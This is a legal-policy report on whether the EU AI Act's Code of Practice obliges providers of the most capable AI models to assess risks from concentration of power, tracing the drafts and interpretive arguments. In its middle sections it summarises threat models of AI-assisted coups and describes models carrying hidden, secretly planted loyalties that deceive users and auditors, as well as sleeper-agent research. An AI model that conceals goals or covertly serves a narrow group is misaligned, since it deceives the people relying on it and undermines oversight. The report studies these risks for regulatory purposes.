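# Does the EU Code of Practice Require AI Providers to Assess Power Concentration? The Duty to Identify Further Systemic Risks

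## The EU's rules on systemic risk from AI models, and what power concentration means

The Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. Most of its rules cover AI systems, meaning finished applications such as software that sorts job candidates. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are, roughly, harms large enough to affect a whole market or society. A July 2025 Code of Practice describes one way to do this and names four risks that every provider bound by its safety chapter must always assess.

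Power concentration is not one of the four systemic risks the Code specifies. In this report, it means that a small group gains or keeps control over a state or society and others can no longer check that group. An appendix to the Code mentions "risks from concentration of power" as an example for a wider search for systemic risks, but does not define the phrase. A provider's obligations regarding that example depend on how the AI Act and the Code work together.

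### Which models the duty covers

The European Commission's *Article 51* text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, sets out two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", judged with appropriate technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The second is for the Commission, the EU's executive, to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel set up under the AI Act. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can change this threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

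The Commission explained its reasoning in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers. The class of models with systemic risk is meant to include the most advanced models at any given time and any others with equivalent impact, so the models in it change as the state of the art advances. In December 2024, only a handful of companies were developing such models.

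A provider can contest the presumption. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument not well enough supported, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk. This process concerns the model as a whole, and a provider that accepts the classification does not yet have to say which systemic risks its model presents.

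*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The most relevant duty here, in paragraph 1(b), is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". It covers risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, adds that providers should assess these risks continuously and carry out the necessary evaluations, particularly before a model first reaches the market.

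Paragraph 1(b) binds every provider of a model in the class, whether or not it has signed the Code. It does not list specific risks, so the harms it covers depend on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which includes effects on public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Article 1 of the Act includes democracy and the rule of law among the things the Act is meant to protect, so it would be odd to treat an AI-assisted seizure of power as outside the Act's purpose. But Article 1 does not specify what a provider must include in its risk assessment.

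### The Code of Practice

The Act relies largely on codes of practice for the detail. Under Article 56, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, encourages and facilitates the writing of these codes. The codes should cover, among other things, the type and nature of systemic risks and the procedures for assessing and managing them.

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code. In a joint statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter say the drafting took nine months and call the Code a voluntary tool. The Code came out on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) deals with systemic risk, and it is addressed only to providers of models in the systemic-risk class. Below,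 "signatory" means a provider bound by that chapter. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean using at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk.

Article 55(2) allows a provider that signs a code to rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard becomes available. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has the same duty but must explain more, because it has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. The European Commission (2025) also tells providers that they can rely on the safety chapter to comply with the Act.

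Relying on a code gives a provider less legal protection than meeting a harmonised standard. Under the Act, a provider that meets such a standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming that it complies with the obligations the standard covers. The European Parliament and the Council stated in Recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, that codes of practice give no such presumption and have "limited legal effect". (The recital refers to Articles 53(4) and 54(2), but the second reference is probably a slip for 55(2), since Article 54(2) concerns the representatives whom non-European providers must appoint.) The Commission could therefore, in principle, find that a signatory that followed the Code to the letter had still neglected a systemic risk under Article 55.

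The same amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding executive measure, and give it general validity throughout the Union. That power might have given the Code more weight; Osborne Clarke's copy shows its deletion. The Commission can still set common rules of its own if the AI Office judges a code inadequate. Until it does, the detailed procedure for systemic risk applies only to companies that have agreed to it, while the general duty applies to all.

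The procedure is a cycle, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes in four steps. The provider identifies the systemic risks its model could pose, analyses how likely and how severe each one is, decides whether the level of risk is acceptable, and mitigates it if it is not. The provider repeats these steps until every identified risk is acceptable. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must complete a full cycle before it puts the model on the market, and must repeat it when the model's use changes substantially or when the grounds for an earlier judgement no longer hold. The signatory describes its method in a standing document, the Framework, and its findings on each model in a Model Report, and submits both to the AI Office.

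Every step after the first applies only to systemic risks that the signatory has "identified". If a signatory does not identify a risk as systemic, the Code does not require scenarios for that risk, evaluations specific to it or a decision about whether it is acceptable.

The signatory identifies systemic risks in two ways. It must always treat four specified risks as identified, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), loss of human control over AI, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation of people. It also follows an open-ended process of listing further possible risks, examining their characteristics and sources, and identifying which are systemic. Concentration of power is mentioned as part of this open-ended process.

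The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

### How a small group could use AI to take power

The appendix entry is only a few words long and does not tell a provider what to look for. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes one version of the danger at length. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published it in April 2025. The paper starts from the observation that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and that each of these groups can refuse to cooperate. AI that outperformed top human experts in the relevant fields could remove that need, and with it this check on anyone who wants to rule alone.

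The first route to this is an AI workforce loyal to whoever heads an institution. Forethought sketches how this could happen without a plot. A government facing a tense rivalry buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. In some circumstances the robots will then carry out an illegal order. In a second sketch, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential directives first and check only minimally for legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts, under pressure, let the project proceed. Strikes and mass resignations would then have much less force than they do now.

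Secret loyalty is harder to notice because the AI appears to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing the interests of a few people. Officials or foreign adversaries might plant such a loyalty, but Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest danger, especially if they have already replaced their staff with obedient AI. A chief executive could then do it without anyone else needing to know, by ordering those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and a later one might end up in military equipment.

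One link in this chain has some experimental support. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, which makes it plausible that a developer could train a model to conceal an aim. These experiments give much less support to the idea that a loyalty would pass intact through several generations of models and then survive a military's own testing. For that part, the argument relies on a scenario.

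The remaining route is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could reserve the strongest systems for themselves, citing security or productivity, and use them for weapons design, hacking, strategy and propaganda. Forethought estimates that if AI systems needed no more computation than a human brain by 2030, a leading company might run between one and ten billion copies. Each could work about five times as many hours as a person, which gives the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate depends mostly on that condition about computation. But a coup would not need superiority over an entire army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

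The routes also reinforce one another. A head of state with privileged access could ask an AI which systems would side with him if installed in the army, and a chief executive could use superior research and hacking capabilities to hide an AI system's loyalty from auditors.

Forethought acknowledges that its main assumption is that AI will become far more capable than it was in April 2025, and that people disagree widely about whether and when this will happen. Two of the three routes also assume that governments and armies deploy AI in central roles. But the argument does not require a single dominant company, a weak democracy or an AI that escapes its makers' control. Someone could seize power with a perfectly obedient model, so the threat differs from loss of control, one of the Code's four specified risks, in which the AI stops following the people in charge.

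The Act does not cover all of these risks. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would seem to include the robot soldiers. The exclusion refers to systems, however, and a general-purpose model on ordinary sale does not obviously lose its status because an army is among the customers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that kept its best model unreleased for its own leadership, the purest form of exclusive access, might therefore not have to assess it under Article 55, at least until release.

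Forethought recommends that AI developers add rules against assisting coups to the documents that govern their models' behaviour, and have independent groups test whether the models follow them. It also recommends that developers audit models, training data and code for secret loyalties, build security that protects against even senior executives, and share capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access. It says governments should require these measures through procurement, regulation and legislation, and have them in place before AI can meaningfully assist a coup. An EU regulation already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Specific scenarios make it easier to judge whether that regulation requires any such measures.

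### Three cases

Case A is coup assistance. A group of officers, or a politician's inner circle after a lost election, uses a released model to plan and carry out an illegal seizure of power. The plotters might ask the model which units to win over and in what order, how to cut the government's communications, or how to word the first broadcast. The provider has no part in the plan and would stop it if it could. Because the model is publicly available, the plotters lack the exclusive access that worries Forethought, and the government's defenders can use the same model. The plotters' advantage would have to come from something else, such as their position inside the state or a copy of the model whose safeguards they have removed. Of the three cases, this is the closest to the misuse that providers already test for, and parts of it, such as an attack on communications, overlap with the specified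 risks.

Case B is a hidden loyalty. A company's leaders train a model to secretly serve their own interests, then sell it in the EU. The model behaves normally in tests and daily use. Ministries, banks and other developers adopt it, and it later starts to favour the leaders, perhaps by slanting its advice or passing on information. The risk comes from the model's development, which Article 55(1)(b) expressly includes, but Article 2(8) exempts development work on a model before it goes on the market. The sensible reading seems to be that the Act does not regulate the training itself, but that a provider who releases the model is responsible for the risks that training has built into it. The case is awkward because the staff who look for risks report to the people who created this one.

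In Case C, an incumbent government or a powerful firm uses AI to entrench itself, making itself hard to remove without breaking the law. A government might automate its civil service with systems that defer to the leadership, extend surveillance under a valid statute, and use a model to look for weaknesses in the constitution that the government can exploit without violating it. A firm might become the only supplier of the AI that ministries run on, until no minister can risk opposing it. Forethought treats some of these developments as steps towards an executive coup, but in Case C no coup happens because those in power do not need one. Each step has a defensible, lawful purpose, and it may be hard to say at which step the danger became large enough to count as systemic. A model's provider also has the least evidence to go on in this case, because a ministry's request for help with automating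 its work looks the same whether or not entrenchment follows.

None of these cases is named among the four specified risks. Where they don't overlap with those risks, a signatory would consider them under the Code's open-ended step for identifying other systemic risks, and a provider that has not signed would consider them under the general wording of Article 55. Must either provider assess them, or may it choose not to?

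## How the duty to look for further risks was written, 2024–2025

The wording of the duty to look for further risks changed in every draft of the Code. The chairs and vice-chairs began work in October 2024, published three drafts for comment and finished in July 2025. Each version had a short list of risks that every signatory had to assess, and a looser rule for other risks. The list shrank from six risks to four, while the looser rule moved from a permission towards a duty. Concentration of power appears on the published lists of risks only in the final text.

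### The three drafts

Under the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024), signatories "will treat the following as systemic risks": cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, the automation of AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Looking for others was optional. Signatories "may identify further systemic risks", considering, for example, major accidents, large-scale surveillance, or harm to democratic processes and human agency. Similarly, under a provision on risk identification, they "may consider additional risks". The draft also contained a general promise to identify systemic risks "continuously and thoroughly", but a provider that never looked beyond the six could have cited the two "may" provisions to justify stopping there. The drafters seem to have expected the list to grow, since they asked readers which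 risks they should add first.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed in December. Signatories now "commit to treating" five risks as systemic, down from six because the drafters had folded automated AI research into an entry they renamed "loss of human oversight". The rule for other risks became firmer. Signatories "commit to considering" risks to infrastructure, risks to fundamental rights, and a catch-all group that included democratic processes, economic stability and human agency. The taxonomy did not specify what they should conclude about these risks.

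Two entries in the December draft, surveillance and the danger of "system-wide reliance on a small number of models", came close to the entrenchment in Case C. In the second, the drafters were thinking of technical failure, not political leverage, but a ministry that depends on one supplier is exposed to both.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, said that Signatories "shall select for further assessment" the same four types of risk that the final Code specifies. Large-scale illegal discrimination was no longer on the mandatory list. The drafters moved the remaining risks to an appendix under the heading "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". The appendix did not mention surveillance, human agency or reliance on a few models.

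The operative sentence, however, was stronger than anything in the earlier taxonomies. It required a signatory to "additionally select" any other systemic risks that it could reasonably foresee its model posing, provided that they were specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. When deciding, the signatory had to consider the appendix "as appropriate".

Although that sentence said that providers "shall" select further risks, the drafters' explanatory notes described these as risks that "providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The notes were not part of the commitments, but anyone who read them alongside the heading could reasonably conclude that assessing any risk outside the four was optional.

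| Version | Mandatory list | Wording for other risks | Concentration of power on the lists of risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six risks | "may identify" | No |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five risks | "commit to considering" | No |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four risks | "shall additionally select", if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | No |
| Final text, July 2025 | Four risks | "will identify", through a set process | Yes, as an example |

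### Why the drafters kept the mandatory list short

The drafters explained their selection of risks most fully in December. Apart from the legal definition and the nature of each risk, they had applied three practical considerations: whether major international frameworks already recognised the risk, whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether there was "established practice", meaning that providers, scientists or others had already shown that someone could assess at least parts of it. Power concentration would probably have done badly on the second, at least in Case C, because a provider sees little of what a government does with its model. The drafters removed the practical considerations in March, saying that they might change and might depend on each signatory's circumstances.

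In the third draft, they gave two other reasons for leaving risks out. They had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They also stressed that some of the omitted risks were serious, but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act (which governs online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (which restrains the largest platforms).

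That second reason works well for discrimination and privacy, where other EU laws already impose detailed duties, but less well for a coup. The Digital Markets Act may limit some of the commercial power that a dominant firm could turn into political power, but none of the four obviously requires a model's developer to ask whether its product could help someone take over a state. The drafters did not discuss this case, so it is unclear whether they set power concentration aside or never considered it.

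They also defended leaving the list open, writing that the assessment procedure could accommodate additional risks later and that this avoided "locking in an inappropriately small set of systemic risks" at a time of high uncertainty. So they did not present the four risks on the mandatory list as the only systemic risks.

### The complaint that the third draft made too much optional

On 18 March 2025, the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* that the drafters had left bias, discrimination and privacy off the mandatory list. Recital 110 of the Act gives these as examples of systemic risk.

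A week later, a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, became public. It came from eight people who had negotiated the Act, including the European Parliament's lead negotiator, several of his counterparts from other parties, and the former Spanish minister who had represented the Council. They wrote that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was now "entirely voluntary", which they believed contradicted the deal Parliament and Council had reached in trilogue talks with the Commission. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

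They argued on legal grounds that the drafters had taken a test meant for models and applied it to risks. Under the Act, the test determines whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. Once a model is in that class, they argued, its provider must assess any systemic risk it may pose, including risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They compared this with the Digital Services Act and concluded that the risks should not have to pass a further test of severity or significance.

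In one of the negotiators' examples, which comes close to power concentration, the providers of the most influential models adopt more extreme political positions, or facilitate foreign interference or election manipulation. As with the hidden loyalty in Case B, the risk comes from the provider itself, so this is the kind of risk a company has least reason to pick from an optional list.

Civil society groups then sent Virkkunen *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), whose signatories included the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, The Future Society and academics from Eindhoven, Lyon and Berkeley. They argued that the change had replaced "a process of risk investigation and discovery" with an optional selection by the companies. They added that independent external assessors would examine only the risks that the provider had identified, and that providers could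 decline to give downstream developers information about risks they had not selected. This would matter a great deal for a hidden loyalty, because the outsiders best placed to find one might never be given a mandate to look for it.

The groups also responded to the reasons they had heard for the March text. In their public explainer, as quoted in the joint letter, the chairs said they aimed to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that "many companies are already using". The groups replied that all but one of the company frameworks cited there made no meaningful attempt to address human rights or child sexual abuse material. This seems to be a fair objection to basing the mandatory list on what companies already assess, since any risk they have neglected would stay off it.

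Under the measure, a signatory that could foresee another systemic risk specific to its model's advanced capabilities had to select it and document the selection in the Model Report. The preamble also stated that gaps in the Code did not absolve providers of their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. In practice, though, the company would have judged for itself what was foreseeable and specific, starting from an appendix that it had to consider only "as appropriate". When the negotiators called the further assessment "entirely voluntary", they therefore overstated the freedom the text gave companies, but only slightly overstated the freedom a reluctant company would have had in practice.

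They had a stronger point about democracy than the word "voluntary" suggests. In the November and December versions, the mandatory entry on manipulation expressly covered election interference and threats to democratic values. The March version covered large-scale fraud and the manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers, but did not mention elections or democracy.

### The complaint that the drafts went beyond the Act

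Industry critics, by contrast, argued that the drafters had treated recitals in the Act's preamble as enforceable obligations, giving signatories duties that the articles do not contain. They also found the commitments on systemic risk too prescriptive, because they would lock in safety practices that were still changing fast.

The definition in Article 3(65) gives this complaint a firm basis. It covers only a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and Article 3(64) defines those as capabilities that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models. Older and smaller models also produce biased output, so on a strict reading the November and December drafts required signatories to assess a risk that Article 55 does not cover. Recital 110 does not change this, because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot add to it. The negotiators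 quoted the part of the definition that lists health, safety and fundamental rights, but not the condition at its start.

There is also a practical case for a narrower duty. Many harms to society depend on how a customer builds a model into a product and who then uses it, and the Act has separate rules for the makers of high-risk systems. A developer that must assess uses it cannot see may do little more than guess. Because the Code is voluntary, every duty that goes beyond the Act also gives companies a reason not to sign, which would leave fewer of them under any detailed procedure. The civil society groups feared that the chairs were under heavy pressure to shrink the Code so that more companies would sign.

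The groups rejected the narrow reading of the definition. Their letter pointed out that under Article 51 a model can be classified as posing systemic risk because its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models, even if its capabilities are not. It would be strange if the provider of such a model then had few or no systemic risks to assess. This is a difficulty for the narrow reading, but the definition still contains the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities".

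The capability condition probably applies, but to each risk separately. It is a reason to leave out a risk that any model poses, but since the same definition names fundamental rights, it is no reason to treat that whole category as optional. Power concentration should also meet the condition more easily than discrimination does. The routes to power that Forethought describes depend on very advanced AI, so the danger grows as models become more capable.

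### What changed in the final text

The European Commission's final text of July 2025 did not meet the main demand of the March draft's critics. The mandatory list still has four entries, and fundamental rights in general is not one of them. But the rule for other risks changed. The final text drops the heading about "potential consideration", and the duty no longer depends on a signatory already foreseeing another systemic risk. Every signatory "will identify" further systemic risks by following a set process, which starts from the five types of risk in the Act's definition and includes examples that signatories "will draw upon". The capability condition remains, but as part of a later step in that process.

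The drafters also made smaller concessions. They restored references to democratic processes and fundamental rights in the entry on manipulation, and added "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the list of possible sources of risk.

One change had the opposite effect, and it affects Case B. The March description of loss of control included scenarios arising from "intentional modifications" of a model, but the final description omits those words. A model with a hidden loyalty remains under the control of the people who planted that loyalty, so it never fitted this entry well, but the March wording would have supported a better argument for including it.

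The final text also lists "risks from concentration of power" for the first time, among the examples that follow the five types of risk. The March appendix ended with risks from "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content", and the drafters inserted the new words in front of that phrase, so power concentration now shares a clause, a little oddly, with hate speech and false information.

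The published drafts and the final text do not show who asked for this. The drafters attached notes to the December and March drafts to explain their changes, but the final chapter has no such notes, and the chairs did not mention the phrase in the statement they released with it. There were many possible sources, because the first draft drew 354 survey responses and the second drew 336. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face worried about "concentration of the technology", meaning that the rules would favour a few large developers. The company, which hosts openly available models, did not ask for a new entry on the list of risks. Forethought published its paper on AI-enabled coups in April 2025, after the deadline for comments on the third draft and before the final text, but nothing beyond the timing connects the paper to the final text.

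The Code does not define "concentration of power", which could mean control of the state, the market power of AI companies, or both. The drafting history gives no reason to prefer any of these meanings, because the phrase has no known author or explanatory note.

### How much weight the drafts carry

The signatories agreed on how to interpret the Code, and they did not list earlier drafts as an aid. According to a recital in the European Commission's final chapter, they interpret all commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. If the appendix on types of risk is unclear, they interpret it in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. They also follow any guidance from the AI Office.

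A court would probably start in much the same place. The EU's Court of Justice usually interprets legislation by its wording, context and purpose, and can also consider a provision's history. But the drafts of the Code are not part of the history of the AI Act, which was already in force when the chairs started writing. At most, the drafts help to explain the Code, which has limited legal effect of its own. The negotiators wrote their letter about the Act itself, but months after it became law. Participants' later recollections of their intentions carry little weight where the adopted text does not express those intentions.

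In a box in the second draft, the AI Office noted that "systemic risk" must have one meaning for all providers, whether or not they sign, and that some of the lists might therefore belong in its own guidelines. The negotiators made a similar argument, citing case law under which only the legislature can set a law's essential rules. That principle would stop the chairs from adding a risk that the Act does not cover, as well as from removing one that it does.

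The drafts are uncertain evidence even of what the drafters meant. In December the chairs warned that they might not yet have reached the parts of the text that had not changed. The absence of power concentration from three drafts therefore does not show that the chairs had considered and rejected it.

The drafts are more useful where the drafters deleted something or refused a request. After months of protest, they removed the March heading that would support treating the entry on concentration of power as a mere suggestion. They also heard demands for a longer mandatory list but kept it at four, which weakens any claim that all signatories must analyse power concentration in full.

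## Drawing up the list of possible risks

To identify further systemic risks, a signatory first lists the risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic" (Measure 2.1 of the Code). If the signatory leaves power concentration off this list, the Code's later steps do not apply to that risk.

The measure has providers begin this search with types of harm, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes them as beginning with the model's capabilities and how these are likely to show up in use. A team that begins with harms to public security or to society has to ask how its model might contribute to each, while a team that begins with what the model does well, such as coding or planning, considers power concentration only if somebody happens to think of it.

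### What goes into the list

Appendix 1.1 (reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*) sets out five types of harm: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then gives about a dozen examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their list of possible risks. Most of the examples name something that could be harmed, such as critical infrastructure, privacy, the environment, economic security or "democratic processes". "Risks from concentration of power" appears near the end.

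The word "could" in Measure 2.1 sets a low bar. A risk qualifies if it could stem from the model and could be systemic. Two steps later, the signatory identifies "the systemic risks stemming from the model", without the "could". A risk therefore seems to belong on the list as long as it is unsettled whether it stems from the model and is systemic. The Act uses similar wording in Article 55, which, as reproduced on euaiact.com, covers "possible" systemic risks that "may stem from" a model.

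Under the glossary, "the model" in risk assessment normally covers the most advanced versions, the corresponding versions with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use. A signatory assessing coup assistance must therefore consider both the public chatbot that refuses to help and the version without those refusals, which plotters might steal or recreate. "Use" of a model means use by the signatory or by anyone else, so the company's own executives count as possible users.

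Signatories must take three kinds of information into account. The broadest is model-independent information, meaning research and data that are not about one particular model. The methods suggested in Measure 3.1 for gathering it include literature reviews, historical incident data, forecasts of general trends, expert panels, public consultations, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. A competent literature review would now include Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups. However, Measure 3.1 does not quite fit this stage, because it covers information "relevant to the systemic risk", and a signatory still compiling its list has not yet identified the risk. Its search has to be more general, and the Code does not specify how wide it should be.

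Signatories must also use what they know about their own model and similar ones, including monitoring data, serious incidents and near misses. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office raised the use of data on models' real-world use and behaviour, to support risk assessments and complement tests before release, at a July meeting of the taskforce in which the Commission discusses the Code with signatories. There will probably be little evidence of this kind for power concentration, because incident reports record harms that somebody noticed. A hidden loyalty is designed to escape notice, and entrenchment may never produce an incident.

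The remaining input is information from the AI Office, the scientific panel and bodies that the AI Office endorses, so the AI Office can use it to bring a neglected risk to signatories' attention. The Commission has not obviously done so for power concentration. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission's summary of the large-scale harms that providers must address consisted of the four specified risks and threats to fundamental rights. A press summary is slight evidence of how the Commission reads the law, but the inclusion of fundamental rights suggests that the Commission does not regard the four specified risks as the whole duty.

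In the Code's recital on the precautionary principle, signatories also recognise that they should extrapolate current adoption rates and research trajectories when they identify systemic risks. This weakens a natural reason for leaving out power concentration, which is that armies and ministries do not yet depend on AI, because signatories should also consider how adoption is likely to develop.

### Can a signatory leave the example out?

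On a strict reading of the appendix, a signatory must at least consider power concentration when it compiles the list, but on a loose reading the examples are only suggestions. A signatory could also decide informally that power concentration could not "be systemic" and drop it before the formal analysis begins.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) shows how to approach this sort of dispute. It examines how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who inside a provider is responsible for managing systemic risk. It uses the ordinary meaning of the words (literal interpretation), the surrounding text and related law (systematic interpretation), and the purpose of the provision (teleological interpretation). It also considers two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a provision in a way that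 gives it practical effect). The Commission does not seem to have published a companion report on risk identification, but nothing about these methods limits them to Commitment 8.

#### The wording

Throughout the chapter, the drafters use "will" for what signatories commit to do, "may" for what they are free to do and "need not" for what they can skip. Signatories "will" identify systemic risks, "will" conduct evaluations and "will draw upon" the examples in the appendix. A signatory that never consulted those examples would therefore break its commitment.

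The wording alone doesn't settle whether a signatory must consider every example. People can draw upon a textbook without using every chapter. A signatory that worked carefully through ten of the examples and ignored concentration of power could argue that it had drawn upon the set.

The Code's glossary entry for "including" gives some support to the loose reading. Under that entry, the word introduces a set that is non-exhaustive but is also "the minimum required by the term referred to". In the passage on candidate risks, the drafters used "including" only before child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, which are therefore the minimum content of the entry on illegal and harmful material. They introduced the risks from concentration of power with "examples" instead. If they had used "including" there, the strict reading would be almost impossible to dispute.

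That is a good argument against requiring providers to list power concentration, but a much weaker one against requiring them to consider it, because the duty to consider it would come from the words "will draw upon", not from "including".

#### The surrounding text

Other lists of examples in the Code support the strict reading. Some carry no duty, such as the list in Measure 5.1, which begins "Examples of safety mitigations are" and lets a signatory choose others. Other lists do carry a duty. Under Measure 3.5, for instance, monitoring after release "will" take into account the "exemplary methods" listed. Appendix 1.1 belongs with this second group, because the words "that they will draw upon" would add nothing if its examples were there only for inspiration.

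The order of the steps matters for interpreting the phrase "be systemic". A signatory first compiles the list, then analyses the nature and sources of each risk on it, and only then identifies which risks are systemic. The appendices supply criteria for that analysis. If a signatory could decide informally, while compiling the list, that a risk was not systemic, it could avoid applying those criteria to any risk it preferred not to examine. The principle of *effet utile* counts against a reading that makes the formal analysis so easy to bypass.

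By the same principle, the words "be systemic" must exclude something. Otherwise a signatory would have to list every harm its model might cause. The most workable interpretation is that a signatory can leave out a risk at this stage if it plainly could not be systemic, but must list it if deciding that takes analysis. Deciding whether power concentration could be systemic does take analysis, so on this interpretation a signatory must list it. The drafters also describe their examples as risks "falling under the five types", so a signatory can hardly object that power concentration is the wrong kind of risk.

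Related law supports the same conclusion, though only in general terms. I-CONnect's *Delegated powers political choices* compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, both of which use the concept of systemic risk. The interests the two laws protect range from civic discourse and electoral processes to public health and "society as a whole". Systemic risk can therefore include dangers to the political order, but this does not show that either law requires an assessment of power concentration under that name.

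#### The purpose

The Code's recital on interpretation favours reading the Code in light of its purpose, which it describes as particularly important because AI develops so quickly. Where Appendix 1 is unclear, the recital refers signatories to the severity and probability of harm and to the Act's definition of systemic risk.

The severity of power concentration is a clear reason to consider it. Few harms are worse than a society losing the ability to remove its rulers, and a seizure of power may be very hard to undo. The probability is more contested. Forethought's argument assumes large advances in AI, and a signatory might honestly believe that AI-assisted coups are very unlikely. But the Code has signatories estimate probability and severity in a later step, with proper methods and evidence about the model, and it would be odd to let a rough guess at the probability keep a risk from reaching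 that step. The definition of systemic risk on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, which are the interests at stake in all three cases.

The best purposive argument on the other side is that a company that spends its effort on a dozen loosely described social harms may do worse work on biological weapons. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter asked the Commission to make clear that the systemic-risk obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The Code's recital on proportionality likewise ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk.

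At this stage, considering a risk means spending some time on the question and writing an entry, not evaluating the risk in full. The signatory has to do more only if it later decides that the risk is systemic, so proportionality is a weak objection to the strict reading here.

#### How firm the strict reading is

Together, the three methods support a moderate form of the strict reading. A signatory must consider power concentration, and may leave it off the list only if the signatory has good reason to think the risk could not stem from its model or plainly could not be systemic. The surrounding text and the purpose support this reading more strongly than the wording does.

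Lawyers could reasonably disagree. Christoph Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI and edits a Cambridge commentary on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, has said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the Act builds uncertainty into the law by making systemic risk a flexible category. Theodoros Karathanasis asks in the title of a paper, presented in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. He is concerned with terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact", which recur in the definition a signatory would cite to drop a risk early.

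The recital requires good faith when the meaning of the appendix is in doubt, which addresses deliberate exploitation. But the requirement does little to prevent a company from adopting the loose reading by honest mistake.

### What kind of power?

A signatory that puts "concentration of power" on its list must still decide whether the undefined phrase means market power, political power or both.

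How a signatory reads the phrase could determine the outcome. If it takes the phrase to mean market power, it might list the risk, observe that several companies sell comparable models, and conclude that releasing one more will increase competition. That may well be true, but the signatory would not have considered whether its model could help officers overthrow a government.

The literal meaning is broad, since the drafters wrote "power" without an adjective. The grammar also slightly supports a broad reading. Most of the other examples are risks *to* something, such as privacy or democratic processes, while this one is a risk *from* something. Concentration of power is therefore the cause, and the harm falls on whatever the five types protect. Both a general and a firm that controls the AI used by ministries can cause such harm.

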